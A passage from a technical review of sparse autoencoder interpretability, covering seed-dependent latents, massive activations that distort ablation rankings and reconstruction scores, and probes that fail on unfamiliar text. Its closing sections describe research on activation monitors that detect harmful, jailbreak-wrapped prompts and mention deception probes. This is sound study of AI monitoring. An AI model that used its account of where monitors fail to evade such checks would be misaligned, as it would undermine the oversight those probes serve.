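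A common seed is harmless in studies of one layer, but it matters in comparisons between layers. Two SAEs of the same width for the same model would presumably start with identical dictionaries, and the residual stream changes only gradually from one layer to the next. Latent 500 at layer 19 and latent 500 at layer 20 would then start the same and train on similar activations, so they could end up representing the same concept partly because of their common start.

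Lieberum and colleagues listed as an open problem whether some latents persist across adjacent layers and can be matched. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) studied this in Gemma 2 2B in *Mechanistic Permutability*. They paired latents in different layers by the similarity of their weights, after adjusting for each latent's threshold, and had a language model compare the labels of each pair. In early layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning. From about layer 10 on, many did, and meanings stayed similar for roughly five layers. They could also skip a layer, translate its latents into those of the next one, and lose little accuracy in the model's predictions.

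Paulo and Belrose think these results probably depend on the shared seed. Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this objection, that latents match only because they started out the same. When Balagansky and colleagues paired latents by index number alone, the weights matched badly, so most latents had not kept their starting positions. Gerasimov and colleagues also report that in GPT-2, the latents with a match in the next layer are mostly the stable ones, which also appear in runs with other seeds. A common start alone would give no reason to expect this.

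Features probably do persist across layers, but the Gemma Scope results can't show how many, because the shared seed may have made the matches closer or more numerous. Balagansky and colleagues also ran their method on Llama 3.1 8B, and *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), which links latents across layers in a similar way, found much the same pattern in Llama Scope as in Gemma Scope. Those results remove the concern only if the Llama SAEs started from different seeds. Retraining one layer's SAE from another seed and repeating the matching would test this directly.

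When a release includes only one seed, users also can't tell how much its latents depend on that seed. They can measure reconstruction, L0, firing rates and label accuracy, but these describe a single dictionary, so a latent that another run wouldn't find can still do well on all of them. Comparing layers would normally be a partial check, but if the layers share a seed, the comparison can make the dictionary look more reproducible than it is.

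Outside researchers therefore had to train their own SAEs to find the problem. Their figures apply to those SAEs and can't be used to calculate what share of Gemma Scope's latents would reappear in a second run. The nearest comparison in Gerasimov and colleagues' results is JumpReLU on GPT-2, where 60% to 62% of latents were stable. Gemma Scope's narrowest dictionaries are as wide as those GPT-2 SAEs, but many of the others are far wider, and wider dictionaries usually overlap less between runs.

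Google could have measured this with less extra work than anyone else, because it had saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, partly so that it could retrain SAEs whenever it wanted. The full release has over 2,000 SAEs, so training a few of them again with a second seed would have added little compute. Gemma Scope 2 does include extra seeds for some SAEs, so outsiders can make the comparison for those.

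### Stable subspaces under unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues accept that many latents depend on the seed, but argue that this is less damaging than it looks. In their main experiment, 52% of latents were stable and about 10% were unstable. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the machine-written descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents.

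The unstable latents also had little effect on the model. The researchers removed random groups of each kind, taking four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable ones were less active. Removing the unstable group barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing the stable group did considerably more damage.

The paper's main claim is that unstable latents lie in a part of activation space that recurs from run to run. Two SAEs may cover the same region of that space with different latents, just as one person can describe every position on a map by distances north and east, and another by distances north-east and north-west.

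The researchers confirmed that this can happen in an artificial example with 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the first 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents of each run effectively occupied 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions among one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents almost as well as they described the first run's. This is weaker evidence of a shared subspace than it sounds, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would already capture about 60% of the squared length of an average direction.

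In a second, more convincing test, the team trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run, then applied it to another. Its F1 was about 0.7 in both cases. Since only about one latent in ten is unstable, calling every latent unstable would give an F1 of about 0.2. Unstable latents therefore do tend to appear in the same part of the space, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains all of them.

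A stable subspace is of limited use to someone who interprets latents one at a time. A subspace with more than 400 dimensions has no label, and they can't tell from its reappearance in a second training run whether a latent for court citations will also reappear.

The small effects found in the removal test are also only partly reassuring. The test left out the 38% of latents that fall between the stable and unstable groups, which return in some runs but not reliably. It also measured average effects on ordinary text. A latent for a rare kind of deception would hardly change that average, even if it mattered a great deal on the few occasions when it fired. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in several models, the latents whose ablation does the most damage are among the least reproducible.

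Balagansky and Gavrilov, who wrote the study matching Gemma Scope's layers, are also co-authors here. They have an interest in showing that latents are more than accidents of the random seed, but their own control experiment shows that a good label is poor evidence that a latent would survive retraining. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few latents were stable, yet many still received labels that predicted their firing well. The kind of label does help somewhat, since GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

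The team also built a more reproducible dictionary. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the result. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and scored similarly on SAEBench. During that training, however, some latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction. The method needs several complete training runs, so people who have only a single released dictionary can't use it.

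### How much more training data helps

Training on more data makes latents more reproducible, but some remain unstable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, they report the share of latents for which the encoder and decoder pairings agree on a counterpart, and the share that also meet a similarity threshold of 0.7.

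| Training tokens | ReLU, same counterpart | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same counterpart | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Matching the reference SAE's latents took far more data than coming close to its reconstruction quality. An SAE trained on 25 million tokens could reconstruct nearly as well as the reference while sharing only 17% of its latents. A developer who stops training when reconstruction stops improving may therefore stop long before the latents have stabilized. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility separately whenever a claim depends on individual latents.

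These figures don't measure the effect of the seed, because the two SAEs in each comparison were trained on different amounts of data. They probably also started from the same weights. The paper gives three example pairs of matching latents, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With thousands of latents in arbitrary order, that would be very unlikely by chance. In Paulo and Belrose's five examples, where the seeds differed, none of the numbers match. If the starting weights were the same, the high agreement on counterparts is less surprising, and SAEs with different seeds might share fewer latents than the table suggests.

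Qwen-Scope's SAEs were trained on about as much data as the reference SAE in this study. They are also wide and use TopK, and in other models both choices tended to make latents less reproducible. Alibaba's training data is proprietary, so only Alibaba can repeat the original runs with a new seed and count how many latents reappear.

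## Why can the most important latents be the least reproducible?

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago ranked SAE latents in ten language models by how much damage ablating them did. In five of the models, almost none of the 50 most damaging latents reappeared when they retrained the SAE from another seed. This is surprising because the model's own behaviour ought to determine which latents matter most, which should make them easy to find again. Delisle and Tan trace the result to one direction in activation space, which accounts for most of the variation in the activations but carries almost no information about the text.

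### Massive activations

A few of the numbers in a language model's activations are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found some 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in only two coordinates, and only on the first token of a text and the first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depends on what the text is about. In Gemma 3 they can exceed 65,536, which is too large for a common 16-bit number format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how this produced infinite values during training and use.

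Models use these tokens as attention sinks. An attention layer has to divide a fixed amount of weight among the tokens it can read, even when none is relevant, and the surplus goes to a sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that these tokens are dependable sinks because the model rescales its activations before the attention layer, which turns all the tokens with massive activations into nearly the same list of numbers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate in the input to one layer controls whether a token gets massive activations.

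A few extreme tokens can account for most of the variance across all tokens. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the rest are near zero. The variance along that direction is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900. If the variance along all other directions adds up to 300, this direction accounts for 97% of the total. Statisticians call the direction along which data vary most the first principal component, or PC1.

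In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. Qwen-2.5-7B depends on PC1 to predict the next token. Its loss (average prediction error) rose from 2.6 to 8.4 when Delisle and Tan fixed PC1 at its average value on every token. But classifiers for sentiment, news topics and emotions were just as accurate on activations without PC1, so they call the variance outside PC1 the "content variance".

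### The top 50 latents

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, usually with five seeds per model. They counted latents as shared based only on decoder similarity, with the usual cutoff of 0.7. They measured the damage from each ablation by how much the model's loss rose. In GPT-2, zeroing one latent could raise perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by 17%.

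| Model | PC1's share of variance | Top 50 shared | All latents shared | Variance explained | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 48% | 99.96% | 33% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 6% | 47% | 99.6% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 40% | 66% | 99.2% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6% | 63% | 99.1% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 4% | 62% | 98.7% | 28% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 13% | 49% | 99.0% | 15% |
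| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 48% | 47% | 98.0% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 87% | 58% | 95.3% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 92% | 58% | 93.3% | 22% |

In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 latents on average had no match in another run. Among 50 latents picked at random, 19 to 27 would have had no match. In the two Gemma 2 models, by contrast, the top latents reappear far more often than the rest.

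These models differ in many ways besides PC1, so a comparison between layers of one model is more convincing. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for 93% of the variance at layer 12, where 8% of the top 50 latents were shared. At the last layer, PC1 accounts for 11% of the variance, and 96% were shared.

The reversal affects only the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, the sharing rate is back to normal by the top 150, and over the whole dictionary the more important latents are slightly more likely to reappear. This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents contribute the most in GPT-2. They removed random groups of latents, so a few dozen unusual ones would have made little difference to their results. Their SAEs also explained only 89% of the variance, against 99.6% for Delisle and Tan's, which suggests that PC1 was much weaker in their data. The reversal still matters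 for researchers who choose latents by ablation, because they take them from the top of the ranking.

### Two latents that cancel

An SAE can rebuild PC1 with one latent that points along it, or with several that point elsewhere and add up to it. Take a flat plane in which the first coordinate is PC1 and the second is some other direction. Two latents of length 1 point 60 degrees to either side of PC1, and each fires at strength $c$:

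$$c\,(0.5,\ 0.87) + c\,(0.5,\ -0.87) = (c,\ 0)$$

The parts outside PC1 cancel, and the sum is exactly $c$ along PC1. The same works for a pair at any other angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees, if each latent fires at strength

$$\frac{c}{2\cos\theta}.$$

At 80 degrees that is $2.9c$. All these pairs are equally good under TopK, so the seed can decide which one the SAE learns.

With a third dimension, two runs can both rebuild PC1 perfectly and share no latents. If the second run also tilts its latents 60 degrees from PC1, but in a plane at right angles to the first run's, each of its latents has a similarity of only 0.25 to each latent from the first run.

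The same geometry makes each latent look important. If a researcher zeroes the first latent of the 60-degree pair, the second still adds $(0.5c,\ -0.87c)$. Half of PC1 is missing, and there is now a large false signal outside it, where the correct value was zero. The squared error outside PC1 is

$$\frac{c^2\tan^2\theta}{4},$$

which is $0.75c^2$ at 60 degrees and $8c^2$ at 80. Zeroing both latents would leave no error outside PC1 at all. Since $c$ is enormous on a token with massive activations, the uncancelled part can swamp everything else the model represents there.

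To see whether this happens in real SAEs, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent that lies outside PC1, leaving its contribution to PC1 in place. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two of the Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. They also measured how much the contributions outside PC1 cancel each other. For the latents nearest PC1 in Qwen-2.5-7B, the squared lengths of these contributions added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum. For random groups of latents, the ratio was about 1.

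Real SAEs use dozens of such latents, which the paper calls tiles, instead of two. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents, and at most 2.6% of them were shared between runs. A few dictionaries also had one or two latents that pointed almost exactly along PC1, and these reappeared in every run. (Gemma Scope's opposite pair of dense latents along PC1 is similar.) In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations pointed at least partly along PC1, which left almost none to represent the content.

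These latents can also be hard to describe. In one test, a language model wrote descriptions of GPT-2's 100 most important latents, and another used the descriptions to predict when the latents fire. The AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing, compared with 0.75 for random latents. The gap nearly disappeared when the two language models swapped roles (0.67 against 0.71), so this result is less certain than the one about seeds.

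### How much depends on the set-up

Setting a latent to zero is a drastic change if it always fires at about the same strength on the first token. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each activation with another of the same latent's nonzero values. With this method, the share of top-50 latents that reappeared rose from 5.5% to 83% in GPT-2, but it was still only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Zeroing therefore explains most of the problem in GPT-2 and much less of it in Pythia-1.4B.

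Leaving out the first token helps in some models. Ranking GPT-2's latents without it raised the overlap between the top-50 lists to 70%, with no retraining. In Llama 3.1 8B, PC1's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% without that token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% because massive activations also occur later in the text.

The Wikipedia passages were also short, at most 128 tokens each, so first tokens were unusually common. For a public Pythia-160M dictionary, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance in passages of 128 tokens and 33% in passages of 2,049 tokens. The effect would probably be smaller in long documents than in the table.

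### How 99.96% can hide a third of the content

PC1 also distorts the usual score for reconstruction, the share of variance explained. If $w$ is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained share $U$ splits into two parts:

$$U_{total} = w\,U_{PC1} + (1-w)\,U_{content}$$

The SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first part is close to zero and the total is roughly $(1-w)\,U_{content}$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $1-w$ is only 0.0011. The SAE leaves 33% of the content variance unexplained, but the total is only 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.04%, so the score is 99.96%. An SAE that rebuilt PC1 and nothing else would score 99.89%.

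This makes scores from different models impossible to compare. In the table, Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest variance explained but the worst reconstruction of content. The Gemma 2 models have the lowest scores, but they leave less content unexplained than four of the models with higher scores.

### The effect in released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan ran the same calculation on public SAEs and divided the unexplained share of the content by the unexplained share of the total. A ratio of 1 means the usual score is accurate.

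| Dictionaries | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | about 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope, without extreme activations | about 1.03 in early and middle layers |

For one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary in the middle of the model, the usual measure gives 12% unexplained, while the figure for content is 27%. All the Gemma Scope 2 results come from the 1-billion-parameter model, although McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for five model sizes, up to 27 billion parameters. The median ratio for the first Gemma Scope was low, but the ratio was 1.56 at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B.

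Preprocessing explains much of the difference between releases. Under squared error, a token whose activations are 50 times as long as another's gets 2,500 times the weight. OpenAI rescaled every token's activations to the same length before training, so an extreme token counted no more than any other. One of its dictionaries had a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on GPT-2's original activations.

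Alibaba removed the extreme tokens instead. According to the *Qwen-Scope* report, these were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, mainly at the first position. Since Alibaba hasn't published its cutoff, Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on six SAEs for Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three removed the same 0.8% of activations. At layer 30, the cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing and left the ratio at about 4, while the two lower cutoffs brought it down to 1.09.

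The ratio of 98.8 includes tokens on which Alibaba never trained the SAEs, so it is not a fair score for Qwen-Scope, but it does show what happens when a user runs them on whole texts. At layer 7, the reconstruction was worse overall than predicting the average activation every time. At layer 30, the extreme tokens made the SAE look better than it was. One dictionary explained 93% of the variance with them and 72% without them. Reconstruction scores for Qwen-Scope are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens they cover, and only Alibaba knows which ones its training left out.

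These comparisons cover reconstruction alone. Checking the top 50 latents as well would take a second training run of each SAE.

### Three remedies

An L1 penalty favors a single latent along PC1 over otherwise equivalent ways of reconstructing it, because a single latent needs less total activation than any pair. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the overlap among the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Ordinary L1 SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose had also found more reproducible, shared at least 95% of their top 50 latents in every model.

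The penalty doesn't keep PC1 out of the other latents. The number of GPT-2 latents that lean moderately towards PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300. These latents still made up 73% of the top 50, although most of them now reappeared. The penalty's strength also has to be chosen carefully, because in a second GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings, the same penalty shut down nearly the whole dictionary and left 53 live latents.

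Delisle and Tan's preferred remedy is to subtract each token's PC1 component, train the SAE on the rest and add the component back before the activations return to the model. In the models with the reversal, this raised the shared part of the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5%. The unexplained content fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in every other model. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction also did 44% less damage in Qwen-2.5-7B and up to 11% less in the others.

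Training without PC1 changed little about the rest of the dictionary. About a third to a half of all latents still had no match in another run, and classifiers built on 20 latents were on average no more than one percentage point better or worse. Language models described the top latents for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B less accurately when PC1 was left out.

People who only have a finished dictionary can filter the ranking by computing PC1 from the model's activations and leaving out every latent whose decoder direction has an absolute cosine similarity of 0.1 or more with PC1. This excluded 0.7% to 4% of live latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 were shared.

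The filter also led to more useful latents. Delisle and Tan picked five latents from each top 50 and edited their activations to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. This never worked with the original ranking in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, but with the filtered ranking it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, which had no reversal, it worked about 65% of the time with either ranking.

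Filtering doesn't change the dictionary, so the content that the SAE failed to reconstruct is still missing. It could also exclude a latent for a real concept whose direction partly aligns with PC1. Ablating the latents that remain also does less damage. In GPT-2, the average damage per latent among the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013.

Other fixes treat all directions or all tokens more equally. Whitening rescales the activations so that strong directions count for less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that training with a loss based on this idea made latents more stable, but the SAE explained much less variance. That drop may be partly due to how the score is calculated, since whitening in Qwen-2.5-7B cut the content error by 39% while the total error more than doubled. *Size Doesn't Matter* uses a cosine-based SAE, in which the length of a token's activations doesn't affect which latents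 fire. On the longest activations in Qwen3-8B, an ordinary SAE's reconstruction was 9.5 times the original length, and the cosine-based SAE's was about half the original length.

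## Do latents keep their meaning on unfamiliar text?

Many latents don't keep their meaning on unfamiliar text, and their labels rarely indicate this. Researchers call text "out of distribution" if it differs in kind from the text they used to train the SAE, or to find or label the latent. A latent that works well on news headlines can fail on French text, medical questions or chatbot conversations.

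### 113 tasks and eight shifted test sets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet is happy. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token of each text. For each task, they picked the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a probe on those alone. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, trained directly on the activations.

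The researchers expected latents to help when good training data was scarce, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have fewer ways to fit coincidences in its training examples than a probe that can use thousands of activations.

To imitate someone with a real task, the researchers used validation examples to choose the best method for each dataset, first without SAE probes as an option and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help on average when the researchers cut the training data or made one class rare, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were flipped. Llama Scope's SAEs gave the same results on Llama 3.1 8B.

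The team then changed the test text for eight of the tasks. They translated three test sets into another language and replaced two others, on grammar and logical entailment, with harder published versions. In the last three, which ask about historical figures, they altered the names or replaced them with those of cartoon characters. Logistic regression often beat the SAE probe on the new text. The team ran this test only on Gemma Scope.

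In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they wanted SAEs to beat the baselines, but their early successes kept disappearing once they built a stronger baseline. An earlier post of theirs, which argued that SAE probes were useful, now has a note that the results are "substantially more negative".

The team worked at layer 20 because ordinary methods did best there, which slightly favoured ordinary probes. A concept that needs many latents at that layer might also need only a few at another. A reader of the summary raised this objection, and the person who replied accepted it in principle but doubted that it would change much.

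### The living-room latent

One of the translated tasks is to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single Gemma Scope latent, number 122774, did this almost perfectly on English sentences, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French sentences was 0.64. Kantamneni and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any translation, and it didn't fire on the French one.

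The latent's meaning may not have changed. It may accurately detect the English phrase but have a label, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", that doesn't specify English. Feature splitting could explain this, because a dictionary with 131,000 latents has room for separate English and French latents. Either way, someone who uses latent 122774 to search French text will miss mentions of living rooms.

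Other latents do work across languages. Anthropic reported this in some settings for a classifier of text about biological weapons. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes that task as depending mostly on vocabulary.

### Coincidence or a narrow latent?

An SAE probe can fail on new text when it relies on latents that fit the training examples only by coincidence. One of the 113 tasks was to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's. The best latent had an AUC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Latent 106376 had an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three news categories. It also separated short texts from long ones perfectly, so the researchers concluded that it was responding to length.

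A probe can also rely on the right latents and fail because those latents don't respond to the concept in its new form, as with "living room". To see whether this or reliance on coincidences was the larger problem, Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which SAE probes had transferred badly. For each task, they had one language model describe the top eight latents and another, OpenAI's o1, rank them by relevance, taking into account how the text would change. They then rebuilt the probe with only the highest-ranked latent, then the top two, and so on. If coincidences were the main problem, dropping the low-ranked latents should have restored most of the lost score.

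Keeping only the top latent restored very little performance on new text, raising the AUC by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for entailment. It didn't help with recognising politicians among historical figures, and the team concluded that this task needs all eight latents. Since latent 122774 alone lost about 0.35 between English and French, most of the damage in that task came from latents that didn't transfer.

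All eight of the living-room latents did worse in French:

| Latent | Label, shortened | o1's rank | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122774 | Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 98707 | Locations, especially indoors | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 100016 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 3 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 7498 | Places within a house | 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 78823 | Places and attractions, travel | 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
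| 116246 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 6 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 40168 | Technical terms | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 51330 | Laboratory materials and equipment | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

(The English scores come from validation examples, which is why latent 122774 has 1.00 here.)

The latent that o1 ranked last did best in French, so anyone pruning latents by label would have dropped it first. The researchers suspect that the label was poor or that the test sentences contained another coincidence.

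Poor labels weaken the pruning test. The best latent for recognising Italy, number 50817, had an AUC of 0.989, but its label is "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps it fires on Italian names and the examples used for labelling happened to be lists of authors. Latent 78823 was the best at spotting clickbait, with an AUC of 0.967, but its label in the table is about travel. A language model that ranks latents by such labels will discard some good ones and keep some bad ones. The drop from 0.99 to 0.64 is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on any label.

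In one case, a latent was more robust to faulty labels than an ordinary probe. Latent 369585 fires on ungrammatical sentences, and it often fired on sentences that a standard grammar dataset labels as correct, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the majority vote differed from the dataset's label on a quarter of them. On those sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression probe trained on the dataset's faulty labels. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate. The team later found that logistic regression could also reveal the bad labels if they looked at the sentences where its most confident predictions contradicted the labels.

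### Can a latent recognise an unanswerable question?

Heindrich and colleagues chose a more abstract concept, answerability, meaning whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,000 latents for a chat version of Gemma 2. To find latents that predict answerability, they searched with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. They then tested the best latents on four other datasets:

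- IDK has questions in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ has passages with yes-or-no questions.
- The equation dataset asks for results such as n × t, sometimes without giving a value for t.
- The celebrity dataset asks for the age of a person who is either a well-known actor or has an invented name.

On new SQuAD questions, the best latents at layer 31 were right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% for a linear probe. Several latents and the probe did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ. Most results were worse at layer 20.

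The dictionaries did contain better latents. When the team searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with more than 80% accuracy every time, but these weren't the latents from the SQuAD search. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. A user who finds an "answerability latent" on one dataset may therefore have found something narrower, such as a latent for reading-comprehension questions that the passage doesn't answer, and missed a more general latent in the same dictionary.

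These figures use each latent's score before the SAE sets low scores to zero. A monitor that only records whether a latent fires has less information. When Heindrich and colleagues used the scores after that step, they found many latents inactive and fewer useful, although some still transferred well.

Ordinary probes also transferred unevenly. When the team trained linear probes on ten random samples of SQuAD, their directions were very similar, but their accuracy on the other datasets still varied widely. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made the results considerably worse for both latents and probes. Part of the problem may therefore come from the datasets, or from Gemma itself, which may not represent answerability as one concept. If a latent transfers badly, a probe won't necessarily do better.

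### What one adjective changes

Heindrich and colleagues slightly reworded the instructions around the SQuAD questions in five ways, and both the latents and the probe worked as well as before. But even a small change in wording can alter which latents fire on a particular word.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, started with sentences such as "This is a shovel." and put up to five adjectives before the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" should keep firing, perhaps joined by some for "yellow". If $S_0$ is the set of latents active on the noun in the original sentence and $S_k$ is the set after adding $k$ adjectives, the share lost is

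$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}.$$

Across 200 such series, the share lost was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with each added adjective and was often higher in deeper layers. The main results come from the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, but the researchers found broadly similar trends in models with up to 27 billion.

Some of this loss is probably correct, because some latents on "shovel" may track the previous word or the position in the sentence, and an adjective changes both. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used that information. On the noun itself, most of these latents had scores close to zero, which suggests that their signal had faded rather than been strongly suppressed.

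Absorption could also explain some of the loss, but Matryoshka SAEs, which should be less prone to it, lost latents in much the same way as other designs. Bolik and colleagues argue that interference between latents with similar directions is too weak to explain the whole loss. In a TopK SAE, only a fixed number of latents can be active at once, so some loss is unavoidable.

The loss matters most to people who compare texts by their active latents, since two phrases about the same object can share fewer than half of those latents. In another experiment, Bolik and colleagues used the overlap between active latents to judge how typical an example is of its category, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is of birds. The results barely correlated with human judgements.

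### Google DeepMind's own negative result

In March 2025, Google DeepMind, which developed Gemma Scope, published a negative result of its own. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether latents could recognise prompts from users who wanted help with something harmful. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this project and the study of 113 tasks, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

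The team mixed harmful requests with harmless ones and disguised some of each. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model past its refusals. They made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and disguises, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

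A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. No single latent could separate even the training prompts well. Probes with about 20 latents were almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected a few meaningful latents to transfer better than a probe using every activation. They add that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had also found linear probes better than SAE probes, in its case for detecting deceptive behaviour.

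One possible cause was the text used to train the SAEs. Google trained the SAEs for its chat models on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without model replies. Training these SAEs further on real chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well. Smith and colleagues say this agrees with earlier work by Kissane and colleagues. The same problem could affect anyone who uses Qwen-Scope's base-model SAEs to study an assistant.

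The SAEs also discarded information that mattered mainly for the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions scored 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts than one trained on the original activations, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, a drop about 27 times as large. After the team trained the SAEs further on chat data, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039. A developer who tests an SAE only on familiar text could easily miss this.

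The team points out that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such giveaways before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe too. Without the SAE, they might never have found this difference, and the probe would presumably have learned to rely on it.

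After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues suggested the field had invested too much in SAEs but didn't call them useless. Nine months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2.

### Does a failed probe mean a bad dictionary?

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may also have good latents for the coincidences, so training a probe on only a few latents wouldn't favor the right ones. They suspect a mixture of these. The test on reconstructions supports the idea that the SAE is missing something, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

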